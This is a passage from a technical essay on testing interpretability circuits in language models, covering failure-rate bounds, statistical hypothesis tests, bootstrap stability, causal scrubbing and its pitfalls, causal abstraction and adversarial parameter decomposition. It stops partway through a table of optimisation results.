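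| Percentile | Margin ε | Confidence | Draws needed | Value to read off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.01 | 95% | 1,282 | The 52nd largest gap |
| 99.9th | 0.0005 | 99.9% | 31,236 | The 16th largest gap |

The bound limits how often large gaps occur but not how large they can be. After 1,282 draws, up to 5% of cases may still have gaps of any size.

It also requires independent draws, and the million crossed pairs are not independent. Each input occurs in 1,000 of them, so an input that always breaks the circuit produces 1,000 failures. Among the ten worst indirect object pairs, one input occurs four times and one patch sentence five times. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest counting the million pairs as 1,000 draws. This is cautious, since the extra combinations add some information, though no new sentences. With 1,000 draws and the same margin as in the first row, confidence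 in the bound for the 95th percentile is about 92%.

If a test finds no failures, a simpler rule applies. A circuit that fails on a fraction *f* of inputs has a (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of succeeding on all *n* independently sampled inputs. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

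If a circuit doesn't fail on any of 1,000 inputs, a researcher can put its failure rate below about 0.3%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 inputs without a failure. A million crossed pairs without a failure would still support only the 0.3% limit.

The rule holds only if the tolerance is chosen in advance, since a researcher who has seen the scores can always choose one that gives zero failures. Both bounds apply only to the distribution that produced the sample. The indirect object sentences used eight objects, so even a perfect result would not bound the failure rate on sentences with other objects.

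### Tests against an ideal circuit

A measured gap alone does not show whether a circuit is good enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question with a set of statistical tests. Each test starts with a null hypothesis, a claim that the researcher rejects only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true.

The tests are based on three properties of an ideal circuit: it performs as well as the full model, the model cannot do the task without it, and it contains no unnecessary edges. Three strict tests use these properties as null hypotheses, so a circuit passes unless the data show a fault. The other two tests are more flexible. They compare the circuit with random ones, and it passes only if the data show that it is better.

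| Test | Null hypothesis | A circuit passes if the null is |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of inputs | Not rejected |
| Independence | The model's scores with and without the circuit are unrelated | Not rejected |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing 90% of irrelevant edges | Not rejected for any edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | Rejected |
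| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing at most 90% of random circuits | Rejected |

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two come from transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from short programs, so the correct circuit is known. Three are the circuits for indirect objects, docstrings and greater-than. The last is an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer, which continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it predicts "ley"). The strict tests gave these results:

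| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass, but see below |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

**Equivalence.** The indirect object circuit outscored the model on 24% of inputs, and the other three discovered circuits did so on 3% to 10%. The test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every input therefore fails, while the circuit described earlier, which scores 8 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest when the model always scores 4, passes perfectly. The test cannot be run on the compiled circuits because their output is identical to their models' output, so neither ever outscores the other. Shi and colleagues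 count them as passing because they are equivalent by design.

**Independence.** If the circuit alone performs the task, the rest of the model should score no better on inputs where the full model scores well than on those where it scores badly. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly the two models' scores were related, then shuffled one set of scores many times to see how strong a relation chance would produce. Among the discovered circuits, only the induction circuit passed, with a p-value of 0.67. But this test, too, can pass a bad circuit. If the rest of the model still did the task equally well on every input, its scores would be constant and therefore unrelated to the full model's.

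A circuit may also pass any of the strict tests just because the dataset is too small to reveal a fault. Shi and colleagues did not study how often this happens. It is more likely with the induction dataset, which has only 40 text sequences.

Removing almost any edge changes the score a little, so a test of minimality needs a way to tell which changes are meaningful. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change in score. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times to get a range of changes for edges that are presumably irrelevant. They then compare the change from removing each of the circuit's own edges with this range, using a stricter significance level when they test many edges.

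About half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the indirect object circuit's edges could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. The paper's results for the docstring circuit are inconsistent. The main results list the circuit as minimal, but in the appendix fewer than half of its edges are significantly above the random ones.

The result for indirect objects seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that all 26 heads were necessary. One reason is that Wang and colleagues knocked out a head's substitutes before testing it, while Shi and colleagues removed one edge from an otherwise intact circuit. Some of the removable fifth may therefore be real backups in the model rather than mistakes in the circuit.

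### Random circuits as a yardstick

For the two flexible tests, Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen number of edges. They compare each candidate with 100 of these circuits and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level only if the candidate beats at least 96.

The sufficiency test becomes harder to pass as the random circuits get larger. The docstring and induction circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the edges.

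Beating a random circuit shows only that the candidate has avoided a fatal omission, because a random circuit can contain most of the model and still be broken. Suppose a task needs 50 particular edges, and a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It will include all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues use the same reasoning to set a stricter standard. Random circuits should match an ideal circuit's faithfulness only as often as they happen to contain that whole circuit. By this standard, the induction circuit came closer to the ideal than the docstring circuit.

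The result of the partial necessity test depends on where the random circuits come from. Removing each of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed.

Strangely, on the indirect object and greater-than tasks, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the circuit. This happened when the replacement values came from a patch input but not when they were zeros. A likely reason is that a model with every part replaced produces its output for the patch input. In the indirect object task, the patch sentence contains neither of the original names, so the logit difference should be close to zero. If only the circuit is replaced, the other parts still process the original sentence and can push the logit difference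 further from its original value. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

Random circuits are also easy to beat. Li and Subramani found that removing a different task's circuit can do almost as much damage as removing the right one. A circuit may therefore beat random ones because it contains components that are important for many tasks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* proposes a different comparison, in which the same analysis is run on a copy of the network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. This comparison helps show whether the method would produce a convincing explanation when there is nothing to explain, whereas comparing against random circuits in the trained network helps show whether the chosen parts are special.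 The paper recommends such comparisons for interpretability in general and describes the tests by Shi and colleagues as the closest existing version. Its own test is on probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations, where the comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

### How much circuits change when the data are resampled

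All of these tests take the circuit as given. But an automatic method finds a circuit from a sample of inputs, and another sample might have led to a different one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation with the bootstrap. They made 100 new datasets by drawing inputs from the original dataset at random, with replacement, so that some inputs occurred several times and others not at all. They then ran the discovery method EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP, on each new dataset.

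They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. The average over three tasks and three models was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this score share about 72% of their edges.

| Model and task | Bootstrap resamples | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 |
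| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 |

The second column, which comes from new datasets produced by the same generators, is puzzling. The circuits agreed much better there, with an overall average of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave a similar 0.80. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust even though individual edges are not. In theory, though, bootstrap resamples should vary about as much as new datasets of the same size, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way. The difference in circuit quality also suggests this. For the first Llama model on indirect objects, the circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap experiment and on 15% with new datasets.

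Part of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also measured the effect of each edge exactly, by replacing its value and rerunning the model. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean, so an edge that matters a lot for one sentence may matter little for the next. With EAP's faster estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A discovery method averages these scores and applies a cut-off, so a small change in the average can move an edge from one side of the cut-off to the other.

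The analyst's choices also affect which circuit is found. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, using different settings and data. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the circuits, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of them. The circuits therefore shared a very small core and left out the same large majority of edges, but differed on most of the rest.

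The Jaccard index weights every edge equally, so the score can be low even when only minor edges change. A few changed edges also lower the score more in small circuits. For example, two six-edge circuits that share four edges score only 0.5. On the indirect object task, the settings that the team compared for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges. These circuits also disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, which was a bigger problem than their instability.

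Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this threshold. The threshold concerns only stability. For the same task in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from new datasets had an average index of 0.80 but disagreed with the model on 77% of inputs.

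Stability may be low because the sample is too small, in which case more data would help. It may also be low because the model contains several circuits that explain the behaviour equally well, like the two chains joined by an OR. No amount of data would then single one out. The bootstrap cannot distinguish between these causes.

### Keeping only the stable parts

Resampling can also be part of the discovery method. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) computed EAP-IG scores on ten bootstrap resamples in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, their entry in a competition for circuit discovery methods. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some resamples and a negative score in others, so it was unclear whether these edges helped or hindered the right answer. The team kept an edge only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay clearly on one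 side of zero.

The filter's benefit depended on the metric. One competition metric rewards circuits for doing the task well, even better than the full model does, and on the validation data the filter improved it in all six combinations of model and task. The other metric measures how far the circuit departs from the model in either direction. The filter made it worse in four of the six combinations, and for Qwen-2.5 on indirect objects the distance rose from 0.025 to 0.285. A filter can therefore make circuits better at the task but less like the model they are supposed to explain.

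*Certified Circuits* goes further and derives its guarantee from resampling. The method deletes each input from the dataset with a fixed probability *d*, runs a discovery algorithm on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if the algorithm chooses it in more than a share τ of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. The guarantee then covers every dataset that differs from the original by at most

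*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *d*

additions, deletions or substitutions, rounded down. The reasoning is that an edited input can affect a run only if it survives the deletion. All *r* edited inputs are deleted in a share *d*ʳ of the runs, so the edits can change the vote for a component by at most 1 − *d*ʳ. The formula gives the largest *r* for which a component with a share above τ still keeps a majority. For image networks, the default settings were *d* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which give *r* = 1. With larger datasets, the method could delete more inputs per run and guarantee stability for up to 59 edits.

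In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were as accurate as circuits from EAP-IG alone, with 58% fewer edges on the indirect object task and 75% fewer on greater-than. Because the 1,000 runs can reuse most of the computation, the procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as a single run.

The guarantee covers only which components the method selects, so it does not limit the gap between circuit and model on any input. A strict vote may also make the circuit less complete. If an algorithm picks one of two interchangeable components roughly at random, each will appear in about half of the runs, and a 95% threshold will discard both.

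## Causal scrubbing: replacing everything the hypothesis says is irrelevant

Comparing a circuit with the full model, or with random circuits, tests which components matter but not what each does. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests both. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the method in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as randomly swapping activations for others with the same meaning under the interpretation. If a head only detects that a name has occurred before, its output on one sentence should work just as well in any other sentence with a repeated name. The method makes all such swaps at once and measures how much worse the model performs.

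### The hypothesis as a triple

The researcher starts with a dataset and a number to explain, usually the model's average loss. (Loss measures how badly the model's outputs fit the right answers, so lower is better.) A hypothesis then has three parts:

- **G**, a graph of the model's computation, including the calculation of the loss. The researcher may redraw it, for instance by splitting a head's output into two terms, as long as it still gives the same result on every input in the dataset.
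- **I**, an interpretation graph, whose nodes compute features that a person can understand, such as whether a number is above 3.
- **c**, a map that pairs each node of I with a different node of G, and each edge of I with an edge of G.

Any node of G that has no partner in I is irrelevant under the hypothesis.

The map pairs a feature with a component but doesn't specify how the component encodes the feature, so the researcher doesn't need to know which activation stands for "yes". The test requires only that the component's outputs on two inputs be interchangeable when those inputs have the same value for the feature.

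### One pass through a small example

In Redwood Research's example, each input has three numbers and a label. Components A, B and C read the numbers, and D combines their outputs into an answer. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D answers True if either is. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number are irrelevant.

The algorithm works backwards from the output. The first two inputs below come from Redwood Research's post, and the others complete the pass.

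| Purpose | Input drawn | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | (5, 6, 7), True | Nothing |
| Target for D | (8, 0, 4), True | One of the first two numbers is above 3, as in the reference |
| First number for A | (4, 1, 9), True | First number above 3, as in D's target |
| Second number for B | (2, 3, 5), False | Second number not above 3, as in D's target |
| Everything C reads | (1, 2, 8), False | Nothing |
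| The other numbers A reads | (6, 9, 2), True | Nothing |
| The other numbers B reads | (7, 5, 1), True | Nothing |

A therefore runs on (4, 9, 2), B on (7, 3, 1) and C on (1, 2, 8). If the hypothesis is right, A outputs yes, B outputs no and D outputs True, which matches the reference label even though the calculation used none of the reference input's numbers.

Now suppose A actually checks whether the first number is above 4. The unmodified model still answers the reference input correctly, since 5 is above 4. But in the scrubbed pass, A receives a 4 and outputs no, B also outputs no, and D wrongly outputs False. Over many passes, mistakes like this raise the average loss.

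The algorithm draws an input for D to set the targets for A and B jointly, even though A and B later replace that input's numbers. If the algorithm chose a yes or no for A and B separately, D could receive combinations that are rare in the data. Redwood Research proves that, at every node of the interpretation, the incoming features occur together as often as they do in the dataset. Subject to that constraint, the replacement inputs are as random as possible.

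Causal scrubbing takes all the irrelevant inputs to a single node from the same random draw, and uses different draws for different nodes. This design choice affects the scores.

### The share of loss recovered

To compare hypotheses, Redwood Research puts the scrubbed loss on a scale:

share recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the original model's loss, and L_shuffled is its loss on randomly shuffled labels. A hypothesis scores 100% if the scrubbed model's loss equals L_model and 0% if it equals L_shuffled.

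The score goes above 100% if scrubbing improves the model and below zero if scrubbing does more harm than shuffling, so it is not a true percentage. A score of 80% also doesn't mean that the researcher has understood 80% of the mechanism. The score depends heavily on which baseline counts as zero.

Redwood Research's experiment on a bracket checker illustrates the problem. A three-layer transformer with two heads per layer classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis is that two heads check whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, and that a third head checks the nesting, meaning that no bracket closes before it opens.

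| Hypothesis | Loss | Share recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Roles of the three heads, without the check on the first bracket | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Roles of the three heads, in full | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how the two counting heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same three roles, plus how the nesting head checks each position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
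| Everything together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

More specific hypotheses score lower because they permit more swaps. The most detailed version combines up to 51 different inputs in a single pass. It also accumulates the errors of its parts, so its loss relative to the original model is almost exactly the sum of the losses from the two hypotheses above it.

A score of 72% is lower than a program could get by ignoring the brackets. If the program always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", the frequency in the data, its loss would be about 0.57 and its score would be 87%. The team later acknowledged that its full hypothesis did worse than such a constant forecast, and that the original table should have included the comparison.

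The scrubbed model does better on accuracy than on loss. It is right 82% of the time, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. Its loss is high because it is very confident when it is wrong, and shuffling the labels raises the loss even more for the same reason. The team expects that adjusting the scrubbed model's confidence would bring its loss well below that of the constant forecast. Still, the percentages are mainly useful for comparing hypotheses about the same model on the same data. One author wrote a few months after publication that they did not really know what a middling score meant.

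### Revising the account of induction heads

The second experiment started with a widely accepted explanation of induction heads, which complete "Durs" with "ley" if "Dursley" came earlier, and showed that it was badly incomplete. In this simple account, a head in the first layer copies the identity of each token (a word or piece of a word) to the next position. When "Durs" appears again, an induction head in the second layer finds the position after the earlier "Durs" and copies the token there, "ley", to the output.

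An attention head has three kinds of input. The query determines what the current position looks for, the keys determine which earlier positions match, and the values are what the head copies from them. Redwood Research's companion post, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tests the hypothesis about each input separately and then together, in a two-layer model with no MLP blocks.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
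|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Adds three heads that attend to repeats of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds special cases for quotation marks and some common tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

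The joint score is close to the product of the three separate scores in every row. For the simple account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. This makes sense if the head needs all three inputs to work, so three fairly good partial explanations can combine into a poor one. The team asked some of the researchers behind the original account to guess the score, and their guesses were roughly right.

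The revisions show how scrubbing can guide research. Matching on several tokens helps because a repeated "Mr. Durs" is better evidence that "ley" comes next than a repeated "Durs" alone. The three heads in the fourth row were a problem because their attention pattern varies from text to text. But they attend to copies of the current token, so their output is almost the same as if they had attended only to the current position. Adding this to the hypothesis raised the query score from 87% to 97%.

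The team had also tried leaving those three heads and the previous-token head untouched, which gave a joint score of 91%. They preferred the 86% version because it explained more of what the heads were doing.

These scores aren't comparable with those of the bracket checker. Here, a score of zero corresponds to a loss of 0.213, the loss when only the induction heads' outputs come from another text. The intact model's loss is 0.160, so the whole scale covers a difference of 0.053. The experiment also used a simpler form of scrubbing, with one replacement text per example instead of a new draw at each node. The examples all ended in tokens for which induction tends to be useful, and the scores were lower when the team included all tokens.

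### How false hypotheses pass

Scrubbing removes every correlation that the hypothesis leaves out. Some of those correlations hurt the model's performance, and removing them can hide a mistake elsewhere in the hypothesis. A good score is therefore weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it would be if removing correlations could only hurt performance.

**Ignored inhibitors.** A hypothesis can pass even if it omits both a minor helper and an equally strong inhibitor, as in the earlier example. Scrubbing randomises both components, and the effects of losing them cancel if each randomised component contributes nothing on average.

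Causal scrubbing can lower a model's error by drawing parts of the same noise from different inputs. Models often use the same neurons for several features, which then interfere with each other and add noise. Suppose the noise is +2 or −2 with equal probability, and the researcher's graph splits it into two identical halves of +1 or −1. In the real model the halves always have the same sign, so the average squared error is 4. If scrubbing draws them separately, they cancel half of the time and the average squared error falls to 2.

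Something similar happened with the bracket checker. In one version of the hypothesis, scrubbing replaced the nesting head's input at each position in the string as a whole unit, and the score was 77%. In a more specific version, each unit was a sum of terms from up to four different strings, and the score rose to 84%. A misleading signal at any one of up to 40 positions can make the head's output indicate an unbalanced string, and mixing the terms weakened those signals. The team concluded that the higher score was not a real improvement.

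Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between features that always occur together in the dataset. If the first number is above 3 exactly when the third is even, then "A checks whether the first number is above 3" and "A checks whether the third number is even" permit the same swaps of A's output. A more detailed hypothesis might reveal the error, because if A supposedly reads only the third number, scrubbing will randomise the first and A will fail. When the correlation is strong but imperfect, a wrong label may lower the score by only a few points. The simpler description of the counting heads in the bracket checker left out one of their two checks and still scored 88%.

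**Leaked answers.** Redwood Research's most extreme example is a game in which a model sees a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model has no idea how to compute. Half of the rounds are EASY and half are HARD:

| Round | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

Guessing scores 0.5 points on average in an EASY round and −5 in a HARD one, so the model guesses in EASY rounds, answers "I don't know" in HARD ones, and averages 0.25 points overall.

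The false hypothesis is that the model guesses in EASY rounds but gives the correct answer in HARD ones. In a HARD round where the correct answer is 1, scrubbing may replace the input with any input for which the hypothesis also predicts an output of 1. Half of these are other HARD rounds, where the model answers "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half are EASY rounds where the model guesses 1, which scores 10 because the scoring still uses the original round. HARD rounds therefore average 5 points. In EASY rounds, half of the guesses are replaced by "I don't know", which reduces the average to 0.25.

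The scrubbed model averages 2.625 points, more than ten times the original score. The gain comes from the sampling procedure, not from the model learning to compute hashes. The procedure needs the correct answer to decide which inputs are equivalent, and its choice of replacement passes that answer on to the model. A score this far above the original would look suspicious, but a smaller leak could offset the loss from a real omission and bring the total close to 100%.

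**Cancellation across inputs.** *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 et al., 2023) tests the method on small hand-built graphs with known correct explanations. In one, the model adds up a list of numbers but always gets a result that is 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that it doesn't matter. Half of the swaps leave this number unchanged, so the error stays at 2. A quarter turn 1 into −1, which reduces the error to 0, and a quarter turn −1 into 1, which raises it to 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100%.

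Comparing the errors input by input would reveal the problem, because half of the errors change by 2. Scheurer and colleagues recommend this, and researchers at Redwood told them they had started doing it. But the original preference for averages was deliberate. If random interference makes a model's outputs noisy, a hypothesis that doesn't explain the noise will fail a test on individual inputs, even when the noise has no effect on average performance. A reader of the post objected that a component with no net effect on one dataset may be crucial on another. Such a component belongs in the explanation if the aim is to predict how the model will behave on new data.

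The same team also found that the method can rank hypotheses well. They tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses about a graph that added four digits in a fixed order. The correct order had a loss of zero, as did the equivalent one with the first two digits swapped. Orders with more of the intermediate sums wrong generally had higher losses.

### Hypotheses that permit too few swaps

A hypothesis can also pass because it gives the algorithm little to change. If every node of the interpretation copies everything it receives, no two different inputs are equivalent. The algorithm then makes no real swaps, so the score is perfect even though the researcher has explained nothing.

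Coarse hypotheses have a milder form of this problem. If a single node stands for "sorts the list", the test can't distinguish between two sorting methods that give the same result, though it could if the interpretation had separate nodes for the intermediate steps. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how specific the hypothesis was, and Redwood Research has no settled way of measuring specificity.

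Sometimes the data are too sparse. A hypothesis might permit swaps only between texts with the same first name at three particular positions and the same surname at three others. Probably only one text in a large collection of web pages fits that description, so it can only be replaced with itself. The method also requires exact matches. If a component represents the share of opening brackets, inputs with shares of 0.500 and 0.501 are not equivalent. For the bracket checker, the team avoided this problem by splitting a head's output into the part that a formula predicted and a remainder, which they treated as irrelevant.

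### Why it is not a proof checker

Redwood Research considered using causal scrubbing like a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows from the ones before. Once a proof checker has accepted a proof, no further argument can make the theorem false. Redwood concluded that causal scrubbing couldn't work this way, because a hypothesis with a good score can lose it when someone adds a true detail. In the example above, adding the inhibitor to the hypothesis would restore the inhibitor's effect and lower the score.

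The causal scrubbing paper therefore treats explanations of neural networks as defeasible, meaning that a reasonable argument may have to give way to a better one. It also conjectures, without proof, that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation, because the problem is probably NP-hard and so has no known fast general solution. It proposes letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis as a remedy.

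A commenter on the work by Scheurer and colleagues suggests describing causal scrubbing as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis, namely that making all the permitted swaps together will leave average performance unchanged. If performance drops, something in the hypothesis is wrong. If it doesn't, this one prediction was correct, but the hypothesis could still be false.

### Cost and later use

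A component may feed several others, each of which allows different swaps, so the algorithm has to compute the component separately for every path from it to the output instead of reusing one result. The number of these paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph.

GPT-2 small, for instance, has 12 layers of 12 heads. A path can go through any one head in a layer or skip the layer, so an interpretation that included every head would have 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths, not counting word positions or MLP blocks. Most hypotheses are far smaller, and irrelevant components take little computation because they run normally on a single random input. For the bracket checker, the team could run 2,000 scrubbed passes per hypothesis.

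Most of the later uses of causal scrubbing listed in comments on Redwood Research's post involve very small models. One commenter found that existing explanations of networks trained on modular arithmetic held up quite well. Two other researchers used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability puzzles. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, calls the results on the indirect object circuit mediocre and considers the method's negative findings its main contribution.

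In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) test a narrower kind of claim, that a behaviour depends only on a particular set of paths through the model. They, too, use their method to refine the explanation of induction heads.

### Comparison with causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the model's answer unchanged. A related approach also makes swaps that should change it, and checks whether the model gives the answer the interpretation predicts.

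In the small example, the answer for the input (2, 1, 6) is False. If we replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), the answer should switch to True, according to the interpretation. Researchers call this replacement an interchange intervention. They make it in both the model and the interpretation, run both, and compare the outputs. The score is the share of interventions on which the outputs agree.

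The method comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. A researcher can change the detailed model and translate the result into the simple model's terms, or translate the change first and make it in the simple model. If the summary is faithful, both routes give the same result. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to features spread over many neurons and argues that it provides a common language for many interpretability methods, including causal scrubbing.

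Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, found that neither test is simply stricter than the other:

| Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Its errors on different inputs cancel out | Passes | Fails |
| Every node copies everything it receives | Passes | Fails |
| It goes wrong only when a component sends values from different inputs to different receivers | Can fail | Can pass |
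| It contains an invented mechanism that never affects the output | Passes | Passes |

Interchange interventions reveal cancellation because they compare outputs one input at a time. They also show that the copying hypothesis fails, since the interpretation has to predict the model's output and a copy of the input doesn't do that.

The third row shows the advantage causal scrubbing gets from following each path separately. Suppose B feeds both C and D, and C also feeds D. Scrubbing can send D the value of B from one input and C the value of B from another. An ordinary interchange intervention can't create this mixture because it gives C and D the same value of B. With one value per node, each run also takes much less compute than scrubbing, because the compute grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. But there are exponentially many possible interventions, and Jenner and colleagues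 are not sure how much a modest sample of them would miss.

Both methods miss the invented mechanism because they test only the final output. If a model gives the same answer to every input, an interpretation can include any number of invented steps as long as they produce that answer. Full causal abstraction would rule this out by also checking intermediate values, but that requires a translation from activations to features, which both practical tests were designed to avoid.

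Jenner thinks many of these differences are historical accidents. Researchers could, for example, follow every path separately, as in causal scrubbing, and still compare outputs one input at a time. He is less sure that they should always choose the strictest combination, because a stricter test may force an explanation to include more of the network, and nobody has established how much the extra strictness helps on inputs unlike those in the dataset.

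## Optimised search for counterexamples

The tests so far mostly use randomly drawn cases, so they can easily miss a failure that occurs only under a rare combination of conditions. An optimised search starts from one case, measures how much the circuit's output differs from the model's, and changes the case to increase the difference.

Let G(x, r) be the gap on input x when the removed parts take the replacement values r. Let S(h) be the score of hypothesis h, and S(h + a) its score after someone adds a detail a. The search then has one of three forms:

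- **Inputs:** maximise G(x, r) over all allowed inputs x, with r fixed.
- **Replacement values:** maximise G(x, r) over all allowed values r, either for one input or on average over many.
- **The hypothesis:** maximise |S(h + a) − S(h)| over all allowed details a.

Gradient ascent suits images and replacement values because they consist of continuous numbers. The gradient shows how a small change in each number would affect the gap, and the optimiser moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that widens it. If a step takes the values outside the allowed range, projected gradient ascent moves them back to the nearest allowed point.

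Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, so a search usually substitutes one token at a time and keeps the substitution that most widens the gap between the circuit's output and the full model's. A 15-token sentence in GPT-2 has about 750,000 single substitutions, so researchers often use gradients to shortlist candidates. Many substitutions would also change the right answer or produce nonsense. If the hypothesis doesn't cover such sentences, failures on them don't count against it.

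Optimisation may be unnecessary for a narrow set of templates. Wang and colleagues drew their names from a list of 100. With 15 templates, two name orders and a fixed place and object, this gives 297,000 sentences. A researcher could test them all, since uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran a million pairs.

### From random masks to adversarial masks

Research on parameter decomposition has directly compared random and optimised tests. Instead of dividing a network into heads and blocks, this approach splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple (rank-one) matrices called subcomponents. Most subcomponents should be unnecessary on any given input, and the necessary ones form a circuit for that input.

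Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, train a second network to give each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1. They then multiply the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask equals r, which may remove the subcomponent, weaken it or leave it alone. The hypothesis is that the output stays about the same for every combination of values of r. Training pushes each g as low as this condition allows.

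This is stricter than the usual faithfulness test, which removes everything outside the circuit at once. In the earlier example with a helper and an inhibitor, removing both leaves the score at 5, but removing only the inhibitor raises it to 6.

Trying every combination is infeasible, so the 2025 method draws each r uniformly at random. One draw per training step was enough to recover the known mechanisms of several toy models.

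Random draws worked less well on language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that after training with random masks alone, an optimiser could choose masks that made the output worse than random. The paper's new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the random masks and gives equal weight to masks chosen by projected gradient ascent to maximise the KL divergence from the original model. The random masks prevent training from stalling early on and ensure that it also covers the average case.

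The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and on average 205 had nonzero importance at each word position. In a control run without the adversarial masks, the decomposed model performed worse, especially when r was small and the supposedly unimportant subcomponents were almost entirely removed.

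The method takes a lot of computation for such a small model. Training took 400,000 steps with three updates of the adversarial masks in each, or 1.2 million updates. To save computation, the masks carry over from one batch of texts to the next. Judging by its dimensions, the network that predicts importance has more than 500 million parameters, several times as many as the model it analyses.

The decomposition also loses accuracy. When the model ran with only the subcomponents of nonzero importance, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

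### What a failed search shows

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition by giving the optimiser more and more steps on a batch of 128 texts:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
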